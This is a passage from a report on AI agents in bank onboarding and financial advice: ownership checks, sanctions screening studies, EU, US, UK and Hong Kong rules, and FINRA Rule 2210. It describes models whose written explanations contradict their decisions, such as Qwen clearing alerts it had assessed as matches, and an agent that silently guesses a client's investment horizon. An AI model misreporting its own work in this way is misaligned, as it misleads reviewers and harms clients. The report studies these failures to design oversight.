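The agent searches company registers and shareholder lists, then assembles an ownership chart. Suppose Ms Adams owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of the client. Her indirect share is 30% (0.6 × 0.5), so the bank must identify her. Conventional software should do this multiplication, and the model should find and read the documents.

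A model can also add a link to the chart that no document supports, for instance by merging two directors with the same name or making up a percentage. Software can reject any link that doesn't cite a retrieved document, but someone still has to check a sample of the links against the documents. An invented owner could lead the bank to refuse an innocent company, while a missed owner could be a sanctioned person. The EU regulation specifically requires firms to check whether sanctioned persons control a corporate client or together hold more than half of it.

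Under US law, a bank must verify who a company's named owners are but need not independently establish that they own it, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*. The bank may rely on the client's information unless it knows facts that reasonably call that information into question. An agent that searches widely will find more such facts than a busy employee would, and the bank then has to deal with them. If the agent finds a conflicting shareholder list and leaves it in the file without flagging it, the bank may be worse off than if nobody had searched.

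In the US, firms also have less to compare the client's answer with. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, finalized a rule in August 2026 that exempts US companies from reporting their owners to it, and it will delete the domestic data it already holds, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026). EU firms will have to consult central registers of owners and normally report discrepancies within 14 days. Except in higher-risk cases, they may ask the client first if the discrepancy is only a typing error or a different transliteration. A well-instructed agent could resolve many of these minor discrepancies.

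Mistakes in a US ownership chart may now last longer as well. Since February 2026, banks no longer have to repeat the ownership check each time an existing corporate client opens another account. The ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026) lists three cases where the check is still required: when the client opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk-based procedures call for it. In November FinCEN proposed making this relief permanent. Holland & Knight report that the proposal would also let banks take ownership information from third parties if the client certifies it. An agent could then fill in the chart from commercial databases and send it to the client to sign, but the client would catch an invented owner only by reading the chart carefully. The proposal is not in force, and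 comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026).

### Screening names against sanctions lists

Sanctions lists name people and organisations whose assets firms must freeze. The United States and the United Kingdom can impose civil penalties on a firm that did not know it was dealing with a listed person, so even a careful bank can be penalised for missing a match. A false match delays or excludes an innocent applicant.

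Screening software raises an alert when two names are similar. An analyst, or now an agent, then compares other details such as the date of birth. The analyst clears the alert if the applicant is clearly someone else, and otherwise passes it to an investigator. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name and a country but have different identity numbers and fathers. A rule-based matching program gave the pair a similarity score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

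A false match of this kind appears in the file as a conclusion based on the name alone. The reviewer should check whether the agent compared every identifier that both records contain. If the agent had two identity numbers and never mentioned them, its conclusion is unreliable even if it happens to be right.

### Tests of language models on screening

Smith and colleagues tested the matching program and several language models on record pairs from a set of 755,540 pairs, most of them labelled by expert analysts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of claimed matches that are correct. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 99.0% and the matching program 91.3%. However, 77% of the pairs in the set were true matches, so a program that called every pair a match would have scored 87%. The set also differs from everyday screening, where nearly all alerts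 are false.

A bank would also care about a trade-off that the F1 score does not show. The published results imply that the matching program wrongly joined about 61% of the pairs that did not belong together, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model small enough for a bank to run itself, wrongly joined about 5%. But the model missed 2.1% of the true matches, compared with only 0.6% for the matching program. Using the model would therefore save a great deal of work but let more listed people through.

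Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, found the same pattern in a test much closer to an analyst's daily work. He created 12,200 fictional customer records, 1,200 of which were based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists, with altered names or dates of birth. Screening software raised alerts, and three open models decided whether to clear each one under a written policy. The policy allowed them to clear an alert only if there was clear evidence that the customer was not the person on the list. Small differences in dates, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as clear evidence. Huyut compared the models with a fixed rule that cleared an alert only when the dates of birth conflicted.

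| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Send every alert to an investigator | 0 | 135.5 |
| Fixed rule on dates of birth | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

The first column leaves out 21 customers whom Huyut's software had built incorrectly. It was supposed to give them dates of birth slightly different from those on the list, but the dates conflicted outright, so the rule was right to clear them. When these clearances were counted as errors, the models looked about as safe as the rule and passed the safety test that Huyut had registered in advance. With the 21 customers left out, none of the models passed. Huyut discovered the fault only because the rule appeared to have missed some people when it could not miss anyone,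 which is a good reason for any bank to include a simple rule in its own trials.

The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek treated minor date differences as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Gemma often mistook reordered or mistyped names for different names. Qwen's errors are the most awkward for a reviewer. In 17 of its 24 misses, it correctly described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, but then cleared the alert. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Conventional software can easily catch this mismatch by comparing the recorded assessment with the decision.

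More listed people were missed before any model was involved. The name-matching software found only 69% of people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, and 74% when a second search method was added. When the software misses someone, it raises no alert for anyone to review and the record shows only a clean result. A firm can therefore find this weakness only by entering known listed names in different spellings and counting how many the software finds.

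Huyut suggests having a fixed rule compare dates and the model judge only names, but he did not test this. His customers were synthetic, and the models were of moderate size with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger ones might do better. It is also unknown whether these models beat human analysts, because Smith and colleagues took analysts' judgements as the correct answers and Huyut did not compare his models with analysts.

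### Why most alerts are false

An example with invented numbers shows how the rarity of true matches affects screening. A firm screens 10,000 applicants, 10 of whom are on a sanctions list. Its system flags 95% of the listed people (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not on the list | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |

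The firm gets about 200 false alerts and 9 or 10 true ones. Only about one alert in 22 is correct, even though the system is right about 98% of all applicants. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-match rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. US banks open 140 to 160 million accounts a year, according to American Bankers Association figures reported in the ABA Banking Journal. If each one triggered a new screening, a 2% false-match rate would produce around 3 million false alerts a year.

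An agent that refused everyone with an alert would turn away about 200 innocent people to stop 9 or 10 who were actually listed. At the rates in Huyut's test, a second check would cut the 200 false alerts to about 36 with the fixed rule, or about one with Gemma. Most of the remaining alerts would still be false after the fixed rule, but most would be true after Gemma, which makes automatic refusal look more attractive. However, many of Huyut's false alerts involved namesakes born at least five years apart from the listed person, and real applicants will not always be that easy to tell apart.

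Refusal can also be the wrong response to a true match. If the listed person has already paid in a deposit, the firm generally has to freeze the money and report it, so an agent that closed the application and returned the deposit could cause a breach. A better design has the agent hold the application, request any missing identifier and pass the case to a person. The firm can let software clear alerts where the dates plainly conflict, and have staff check a sample of the alerts that a model clears based on the name.

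### Political exposure and the risk rating

Firms also look for politically exposed persons, who hold or have held prominent public office. Most have done nothing wrong, but their positions give them more opportunity for corruption. In the EU and the UK, the firm must look into the source of the person's wealth and a member of senior management must approve the relationship, so an agent cannot accept such a client by itself. The same rules apply to the person's relatives and close associates. UK firms must also start by assuming that UK politicians present a lower risk than foreign ones. US firms have no general duty to screen for political exposure, but they must apply extra scrutiny to private banking accounts for senior foreign political figures.

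The agent then combines its findings into a risk rating. US firms must understand the customer well enough to develop a risk profile. The EU regulation requires an individual analysis and lists factors that raise the risk, such as a cash-intensive business, an unusually complex ownership structure or residence in a country with weak controls. The list is open-ended, but it does not include having a foreign-sounding surname, and a rating raised for that reason would be hard to defend. A rating that is too low can also last a long time, because EU firms will have to update the information on higher-risk clients at least once a year, but on other clients only once every five years.

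Many firms also search for adverse media, meaning news that links a person to crime. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that retrieves ten web results for a name, scores each document on three questions and then gives an overall risk score from 0 to 1. They tried it with three language models on four groups of people:

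| Group | Range of average scores across the three models |
|---|---|
| Prominent computer scientists ("clean" names) | 0.015–0.029 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.063–0.087 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167–0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730–0.863 |

The order is sensible, but the well-known researchers and the sanctioned people were fairly easy cases. The researchers have plenty of harmless web pages about them, and a search for a sanctioned person is likely to return news of the sanctions, which list screening would have found anyway. The watchlist group better shows how much the agent adds, and its average score was low. Averages also don't show how many innocent people would score above a bank's chosen threshold.

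For one question, the model scores its confidence that a document describes "a person named" so-and-so, and a report about a criminal who shares the applicant's name could fit that description. A bank using such an agent would need a second check that the article concerns this applicant, for example by age, town or employer. Without that check, the file could contain a genuine news report and a confident summary, both about the wrong person.

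### Accepting, refusing or escalating

Under the EU regulation, a firm that cannot complete due diligence must refuse the client and must consider reporting a suspicion to the authorities. The UK regulations are similar. An agent should not automatically refuse a client whenever a check cannot be completed, since if a register is offline for an hour, the check only has to wait. EU firms must also record each refusal and the reasons for it, which lets a reviewer check a rejected applicant's complaint against the record.

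Article 76(5) of the EU regulation deals directly with automated decisions, including those that involve AI systems. It permits them on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the firm obtained for due diligence.
- Any decision to accept, refuse or keep a client, or to increase or reduce the checks on one, must have "meaningful human intervention" to make sure that it is accurate and suitable.
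- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicion.

The human intervention requirement therefore applies from 10 July 2027, and it covers acceptance as well as refusal. A firm that let an agent open accounts for low-risk applicants and looked only at monthly totals would struggle to meet it. The article does not define "meaningful" or state when the person must intervene, but the natural reading is that someone considers each decision and has the power to change it. If a review after a complaint were enough, as firms might argue, the requirement would add very little to the customer's right to challenge the decision, which is a separate condition. An onboarding time of less than a minute would be difficult to reconcile with a person considering each decision, unless the minute covers only the agent's preparation of the file.

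It is less certain whether the article covers the smaller steps leading to a decision. Huyut points out that if clearing a sanctions alert counts as such a decision, a model that sends fewer alerts to staff also reduces human involvement in the cases it clears. He recommends that people review a sample of the cleared alerts, because a listed person the model missed would be among them. This is sensible whatever the courts decide, since reviewers who see only escalated cases cannot find those misses.

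The same regulation will also forbid EU firms to outsource decisions on a client's risk profile or on whether to accept a client, with an exception for some investment funds. A bank that runs a vendor's software on its own systems, under its own criteria, probably complies. If the vendor runs the service and the bank automatically acts on each "accept", a supervisor could reasonably conclude that the vendor is making the decision.

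The US and UK anti-money-laundering rules have no equivalent of Article 76(5), although data protection law also restricts automated decisions in the UK and the EU. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) describes a company that rejected applicants by algorithm, without human oversight, and didn't sufficiently explain the decisions when the applicants used their data protection rights to ask. A bank whose onboarding agent records only a score would have similar trouble explaining its rejections.

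Wrongful refusals can fall mainly on particular groups, and a reviewer can't see this from a single file. People whose names are common or can be transliterated in several ways attract more false alerts. If a bank loosens its name matching to catch the Turkish spellings that Huyut's software missed, it will also stop more innocent people with similar names. The bank can detect the pattern by comparing alert and refusal rates across nationalities, document types and the languages names come from. It should also compare waiting times, because an agent can in effect refuse people by repeatedly asking them for more documents.

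The American proposal could easily lead to this kind of error. It would stop banks from accepting an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the US tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, as identification for the owner of a corporate client. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that the change is limited to beneficial owners. An agent with a loosely worded instruction might apply it to everyone and refuse individuals who are entitled to open an account with that number. The proposal would also expressly permit questions about immigration status where the risk warrants them, and Crowell & Moring warn that banks that ask such questions could face discrimination claims. The proposal does not define the risk indicators that would justify such questions, so a bank would need to decide when its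 agent may ask them.

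## Producing a plan or recommendation

Once a client has an account, an agent can recommend what to put in it. The agent can produce a written plan in one conversation, and the client may read it before anyone at the firm does.

### From fact-finding to a plan

The model generates questions in everyday language and copies the client's answers into set fields, such as income, risk tolerance and the date the client needs the money. It then makes a tool call to projection software, which might calculate what £300 a month could be worth in 20 years under good and bad market returns. The model drafts a recommendation, with reasons, using the projections and the firm's list of permitted products.

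Mistakes in fact-finding are the hardest to detect. An onboarding agent can compare a date of birth with a passport, but no document shows when a client hopes to buy a house or how she would react to losing a fifth of her savings. The agent depends on what she tells it, so it has to ask the right questions. If it fills a gap with a guess, the projection software will still return a precise figure, and the model will write a fluent plan based on it.

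### Where information becomes advice

EU and UK rules impose their most extensive duties on firms that make a personal recommendation. A firm does this when it recommends that someone buy, sell or keep a particular investment, and either presents the recommendation as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers and brokers, looks at the facts of each case to decide whether a firm has made a recommendation, including whether a message could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and how closely the firm has tailored it to the person.

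*Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary* (Davies, 2026) gives the example of an ISA, a UK account in which savings and investments grow tax-free. An AI system that explains an ISA is providing information, but Davies is concerned about how quickly a more autonomous system can move from explaining to recommending an action and carrying it out.

A conversational agent can move from general information to a personal recommendation without any change of subject. Suppose a woman asks what a bond fund is, and the agent explains. She mentions that she is 34, has £60,000 in cash and doesn't mind some risk. A few messages later she asks whether funds that track share indexes are any good. The agent replies that, with decades until retirement, she would do well in a particular global tracker fund. Her last question was general, but the model's input still contained her age and savings,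 and the agent used them to recommend a product, which a leaflet on index funds could not do.

People most want AI help with some of the subjects where the line matters most. Freshfields reports that research for the Mills Review found the strongest demand in areas such as debt advice, pensions and investments. According to *Does agentic AI count as regulated advice?*, a blog post by the vendor Aveni, the review calls highly personalised help from AI models "advice-like support". The term describes what users experience, but a firm cannot tell from it which rules apply to a given reply.

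A reply that presents a fund as right for the client is still a personal recommendation, even with a disclaimer at the top of the chat. Software controls offer more protection. A firm can withhold product names from an agent meant only to give information, or hold any draft reply that names a product after the client has disclosed personal facts. Both controls are crude and will block some harmless replies, but the firm can test them more easily than an instruction to the model not to give advice.

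### Targeted support in the UK

The UK now has a regulated service called targeted support, which falls between general information and personal advice. The FCA's board confirmed the rules on 26 February 2026, according to the FCA's *PS25/22*. A firm defines groups of consumers with shared characteristics and prepares a ready-made suggestion for each group. For example, it might suggest a low-cost diversified fund to people under 50 who hold more than a year's salary in cash and have no investments.

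CMS's *Targeted support* explains that in targeted support, the firm judges suitability for the group when it writes the suggestion. A&O Shearman describes the service as one-off, with no continuing assessment, and notes that firms need not apply the usual suitability requirements to the individual. According to Linklaters, the FCA changed its original proposals so that firms cannot define groups of consumers in the detail that an adviser would normally consider. Firms must also label the service as targeted support, according to JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support*.

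This arrangement suits an agent in one respect, because staff can approve every suggestion before launch and the agent selects a text instead of writing one. However, a firm must not proceed if it knows, or reasonably ought to know, that the suggestion may be unsuitable for the person. According to CMS, a firm might know this from information the consumer volunteers, for example.

Consumers volunteer far more information in a chat than in a web form with six tick boxes. If a consumer in the group above writes that she is about to buy a flat, the agent should not suggest the fund. It cannot adapt the suggestion to her plans either, because that would probably be a personal recommendation, so it has to stop or refer her to an adviser. A firm may be safer using the form unless it has good evidence that its agent recognises such remarks.

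### The duties attached to a recommendation

In the United States, the legal duty to the client depends on who makes the recommendation. An investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Throughout the relationship, the adviser must understand the client's objectives, advise in the client's best interest and deal fairly with its own conflicts of interest.

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, applies to brokers when they recommend securities to retail customers. A broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and must not put its own interest first. The rule lists relevant facts about the customer, including age, tax status, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk. The duty applies when the broker makes the recommendation, and the broker generally does not have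 to monitor the account afterwards unless it has agreed to.

Under MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, a firm may recommend only what fits the client's finances, knowledge, tolerance for loss and objectives, including how long the client wants to hold the investment. The firm must take reasonable steps to check that the client's answers are reliable and consistent, and it must not make a recommendation if it lacks the necessary information. It must also give the client a written report explaining why the advice is suitable. The detailed rules state that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the suitability assessment.

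The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's securities regulators, applied these duties to AI in a statement of 30 May 2024, *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement identifies biased algorithms, poor data and a lack of transparency as risks. FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services* reports that management bodies remain responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA (2024) calls the guidance initial and expects firms to comply with existing requirements, so advice from a language model has to pass the same suitability test as any other advice.

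The UK kept much the same suitability test for personal recommendations after leaving the EU. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A firm that records a sound reason for a recommendation might still breach the Duty if it could foresee that clients would misunderstand the plan and act on it wrongly.

### Whether a person must review the advice first

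Hong Kong has the most specific rule. Its Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024, effective immediately (Clifford Chance, *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations*, 2024). The circular covers licensed firms that use their own models or third-party products (A&O Shearman, *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*).

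The circular treats investment recommendations, advice and research from a language model as high-risk, according to Freshfields. For these uses, a firm must monitor the output for accuracy and have a human in the loop "to review all AI model output before any outcome is actioned".

This wording is better read as requiring review before the client receives the advice. Sending the advice is itself an action by the firm, and the client could then trade through another broker without the firm knowing. The requirement also covers research, which often leads to no order through the firm. Some doubt remains, because a firm could argue that nothing has been "actioned" until someone places an order. A cautious firm in Hong Kong would therefore let the agent collect facts in a live conversation but deliver the recommendation later, after a person has read it.

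The main US, EU and UK duties do not require this step.

| Regime | What the firm must achieve | Must a person review each recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| US investment advisers | Advice in the client's best interest throughout the relationship | No |
| US brokers | A reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in the customer's best interest | No |
| EU investment advice | A suitable recommendation and a written explanation | No |
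| UK personal advice | A suitable recommendation that also meets the Consumer Duty | No |
| UK targeted support | A suggestion that suits the group, withheld if known facts make it doubtful for the individual | No |
| Hong Kong, advice from a language model | Suitable advice with accurate output | Yes |

A firm outside Hong Kong can still review every plan, and a small firm with an untested agent probably should. Holding firms responsible only for the result makes cheap advice possible for people who would never pay an adviser. But it protects clients less against mistakes that take years to appear, because by then they have lost the money.

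### The precedent of robo-advisers

Firms were offering automated advice without a human reviewer long before language models. A robo-adviser's client completes a short online questionnaire, and fixed rules turn the answers into a portfolio. SEC staff guidance on these services, issued in 2017, focused on clear disclosure, whether the questionnaire collected enough information, and whether the firm tested and supervised its software. It did not require anyone to approve each portfolio.

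In the largest enforcement case, reviewing individual portfolios would not have been enough. In June 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over the Schwab Intelligent Portfolios service, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The service charged no advisory fee, but it kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. The SEC found that Schwab had told clients a disciplined investment method determined the amount of cash, but Schwab's own data showed that holding this cash would earn clients less for the same level of risk in most market conditions.

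The fault was in the design of the portfolios and in what Schwab told clients about them. A reviewer who compared one client's portfolio with her questionnaire would have found nothing wrong, because the same cash policy applied to everyone. An agent could repeat this fault if its list of permitted products favours those that pay the firm most. Someone at the firm therefore has to examine the list and the agent's instructions as well as the plans.

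Robo-advisers are a weaker precedent for testing. A questionnaire with six questions and five possible answers to each has 15,625 combinations, and a firm can test them all before launch. Clients can tell an agent the same thing in endless ways, and small changes in wording may change its advice. The firm can only test a sample, so it helps to know where language models tend to go wrong.

### How much of the client's situation the models use

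*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether models use a client's whole profile. Ross and Lo created 1,000 synthetic clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

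In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon counted for much less, and income for very little. The largest model, GPT-5.4, spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo also made the models search the web before answering. Searching improved diversification, but for the three GPT-5.4 models it made different clients' portfolios more alike.

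The experiment had no correct portfolio to compare the recommendations with. Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice should not depend so heavily on one answer, whatever the right allocation is. This is persuasive, but their measure is an average over all clients, and only a few have the short horizon that would matter most to their advice. A model could advise those few correctly and still appear to give the horizon little weight. A firm can test this by taking 100 client profiles, changing only the time until the client needs the money from 20 years to two, and checking that the share of stocks falls sharply in every case.

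### The same client on two different days

Relying on stated risk tolerance is a bigger problem because people often change their answers. In a US panel survey that offered four answers, 41% of households chose a different one two years later. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 800 of these households to measure the effect on advice. They gave seven current models each household's age, education, income and wealth, and changed only the risk answer, from the one given in 2007 to the one given in 2009. They also repeated some prompts exactly to see how much the advice varied by chance.

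The table shows the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
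| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The models were quite consistent when the inputs stayed the same, but very sensitive to one answer that people often change. On a sample of 100 households, telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest made little difference, so a firm cannot meet its legal duty by writing that duty into the prompt.

Some movement is reasonable, because a client's attitude can really change. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much by treating each answer as the client's true attitude plus random error. They put the reliability of the answer, ρ, at 0.47, based on how closely the 2007 and 2009 answers matched. The household's other facts predicted a share R² of 0.21 of the variation in answers. The weight that an adviser should give to a change in the answer is then

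λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

On this estimate, a client whose answer moves one step up the scale has probably become only a third of a step more willing to take risk. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this implies. That result assumes that most changes in the answers were error, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and must have changed some people's minds. Even at an assumed reliability of 0.8, higher than in any comparable repeat test that Bakshi and colleagues know of, six of the seven models moved their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should have.

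Younger clients received the least stable advice. For households under 40, the recommended share of stocks moved by 20.4 points on average, compared with 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Changes were also larger for the poorest third than for the richest third (17.1 points against 11.2). Much of that gap reflects age, since poorer households tend to be younger. After adjusting for age, income and education, no clear effect of wealth remained.

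Human advisers often tailor their advice too little. Bakshi and colleagues cite research showing that they often give similar portfolios to very different clients, and other research in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as that of human advisers. These results do not show which kind of adviser serves clients better.

A firm might try to fix the problem by warning the model that clients' answers about risk are unreliable. When Bakshi and colleagues tried this, the warning made the advice steadier for most models, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk. That overrides a clear instruction from any client who meant it.

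Asking the client about the discrepancy worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, each client gave a new answer one step away from the old one. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed that the change was deliberate, the models followed it fully. One more question costs the firm almost nothing, although real clients will often reply less clearly than the scripted ones.

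Changing the model can also change the advice. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, found substantial differences between the risk profiles that GPT, Gemini and Llama models adopt by default. If a vendor replaces one model with another, clients could receive riskier plans even if their answers have not changed.

### Plans over a lifetime

Most of these tests use profiles that researchers wrote or assembled. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) instead asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and request advice in their own words. They gave these prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year. They compared the results with people's actual behaviour and with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to save and spend over a lifetime.

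The advice mostly improved on what people actually do. Nearly all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by the age of 30, and they mostly held diversified funds rather than individual stocks or cryptocurrency. The errors tended towards too much thrift, with people spending too little of their savings in retirement and cutting their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough money to avoid it. The model also tended to recommend round numbers and rarely rebalanced portfolios after markets moved. Newer and rival models gave similar results.

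The AI advice recommended a smaller share of stocks to women than to men. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in diversified stock funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label alone. Race labels had essentially no effect. The differences in investment advice would leave women with about $50,000, or 4%, less wealth at 60, according to MIT Sloan, and the gap was about the same for people with less financial knowledge.

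A firm can remove the effect of the label by not passing the client's sex to the model when it has no bearing on the plan. Most of the gap would remain, because clients who ask narrower questions would still get different answers. Asking every client the same fact-finding questions should help, and Choukhmane and colleagues found that a more structured prompt improved some parts of the advice.

### Whether clients notice bad advice

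If clients could recognise poor advice, they would have some protection when nobody at the firm reviews it. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can do this. They recruited 64 people from a university, 60 of whom gave usable data, and each played an investor described in a written story. An agent using Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, interviewed the participants about their preferences and then discussed four stocks with them. The participants ranked the stocks.

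On average, a human expert identified 85% of the investors' preferences and the agents identified 70%. The gap was small for cautious and growth-seeking investors, but the agents identified only 53% of the risk-taking investor's preferences, which is close to guessing. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed. The comparison is rough because the expert handled only three conversations for each type of investor.

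Takayanagi and colleagues then compared participants' rankings with a financial expert's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Participants scored 0.11 with an agent that had no information about their preferences and 0.48 with one that had identified most of them correctly. When the agent had identified their preferences incorrectly, they scored −0.23, so its help tended to steer them towards the wrong stocks.

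Participants rated an agent that used their preferences about the same as one that did not for trust, usefulness and understanding of their needs. Only their ratings of information quality clearly differed. In a separate comparison, participants were more willing to use an outgoing agent than a careful, reserved one, although they ranked stocks less accurately with the outgoing agent (0.12 against 0.26).

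This study was small and its participants were role-playing, and current models would probably conduct much better interviews. But better models may not help clients judge advice, because the difficulty comes from the client's lack of knowledge. A firm should therefore not treat high satisfaction scores or a lack of complaints as evidence that its agent's recommendations are suitable.

### A plan for money needed in two years

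The 34-year-old from the earlier example, who has £60,000, now asks the firm's agent for a full plan. She rates her willingness to take risk at 8 out of 10 and mentions that the money is "for the flat". She plans to buy in two years, but the agent never asks her when she will need the money.

The projection software needs an investment horizon. The model has no date from the client, so it enters 33 years, the time until she turns 67. The software returns an attractive long-term forecast, and the agent recommends putting 85% of the money, or £51,000, into shares and the rest into bonds. If shares have fallen 30% by the time she buys the flat, and the bonds have kept their value, she will have lost £15,300 and have £44,700 left.

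The missing fact is the date she needs the money. She answered the question about risk honestly, but her answer described how she feels about losses and didn't show whether she can wait for a recovery. The plan also reads well. It cites her age, savings and risk tolerance, and it would suit someone else her age who was investing for retirement.

A check on the source of the time horizon would have stopped this plan. Before each projection, conventional software would look for a client message that states the horizon, and block the tool call if there was none. The agent would then have to ask the client, she would say two years, and an automatic limit on shares for money needed within, say, five years would reject an 85% allocation. Many firms would think first of that limit, but on its own it would have passed this plan because the horizon was recorded as 33 years.

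An EU firm that recommended this plan would have broken the rule against advising without the necessary information. A US broker would struggle to show a reasonable basis for it, because the time horizon and the need for cash are on the regulator's list. Under targeted support, the firm should not have made the suggestion after she mentioned the flat. In Hong Kong, an employee would have read the plan first, but would have had little reason to question the 33-year figure unless the file showed that the model had supplied it.

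## Sending messages to customers without prior review

A firm that produces a few dozen financial plans a week can have someone read each one before the client does. This is impractical for an agent that writes 50,000 messages a month, and neither US nor UK rules require it. US brokers need a supervisor's prior approval mainly for messages that recommend or promote something to more than 25 retail investors. UK rules set no such threshold, but they hold the firm responsible for the content of every message. In both countries, staff can check most of an agent's messages after it sends them.

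### The three classes in FINRA Rule 2210

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* divides brokers' written messages, including electronic ones, into three classes according to who receives them.

| Class | Recipients | Must a principal approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | No, but the firm must supervise and review it |
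| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | Yes, with exceptions |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |

A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account, so the term also covers applicants who receive messages from an onboarding agent. Institutional investors include banks, insurers, government bodies, larger pension plans and individuals with at least $50 million in assets. A broker cannot treat a message as institutional if the broker has reason to believe that retail investors will receive it. If an agent writes a fund summary for a pension plan's trustees to pass on to 300 members, the summary is a retail communication.

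The most important exception for agents covers retail communications that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not promote the firm's products or services. The firm can send these to any number of people without prior approval if it reviews them as it does correspondence, under its Rule 3110 supervisory system. Another exception covers posts in an online interactive forum, such as replies in a social media thread. It is doubtful whether a private chat window on the broker's own website counts as such a forum, because nobody else can join the discussion.

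It is therefore easier to check a message's content before counting its recipients. An agent can ask 4,000 applicants for a missing bank statement without a principal's approval. If the message suggests that clients move spare cash into a bond fund, a principal must approve it before it goes to more than 25 people. A broker that promotes a specific mutual fund in a retail communication must generally also file the text with FINRA within 10 business days of first use.

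The main content standards apply to all three classes. Messages must be fair and balanced, and must not exaggerate or leave out facts whose absence would mislead. They may not predict or project performance, with a few exceptions such as analysis tools that meet a separate FINRA rule. If an agent tells one client that a fund "should make about 8% a year", the firm is in breach, even though nobody had to approve the message.

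In early July 2026, the latest amendment listed for the rule dated from August 2019, before brokers had language models that could write to clients. FINRA has addressed these models through guidance instead. In 2024 it said that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three classes, depending on the type and number of recipients. Some of the rule is still worded for human authors. When no principal has approved a retail or institutional communication in advance, the firm's records must name the person who prepared or distributed it, so a firm using an agent has to decide in advance which employee to name.

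### When separate messages become one mass mailing

The rule depends on how many people receive a communication, but it does not define when two slightly different texts are the same communication. An agent can easily send 40 clients messages about the same bond fund, each with a different opening and the client's own name and cash balance. Read literally, the rule treats these as 40 pieces of correspondence. A FINRA examiner could more plausibly treat them as one retail communication, because a single instruction produced the same suggestion for every client.

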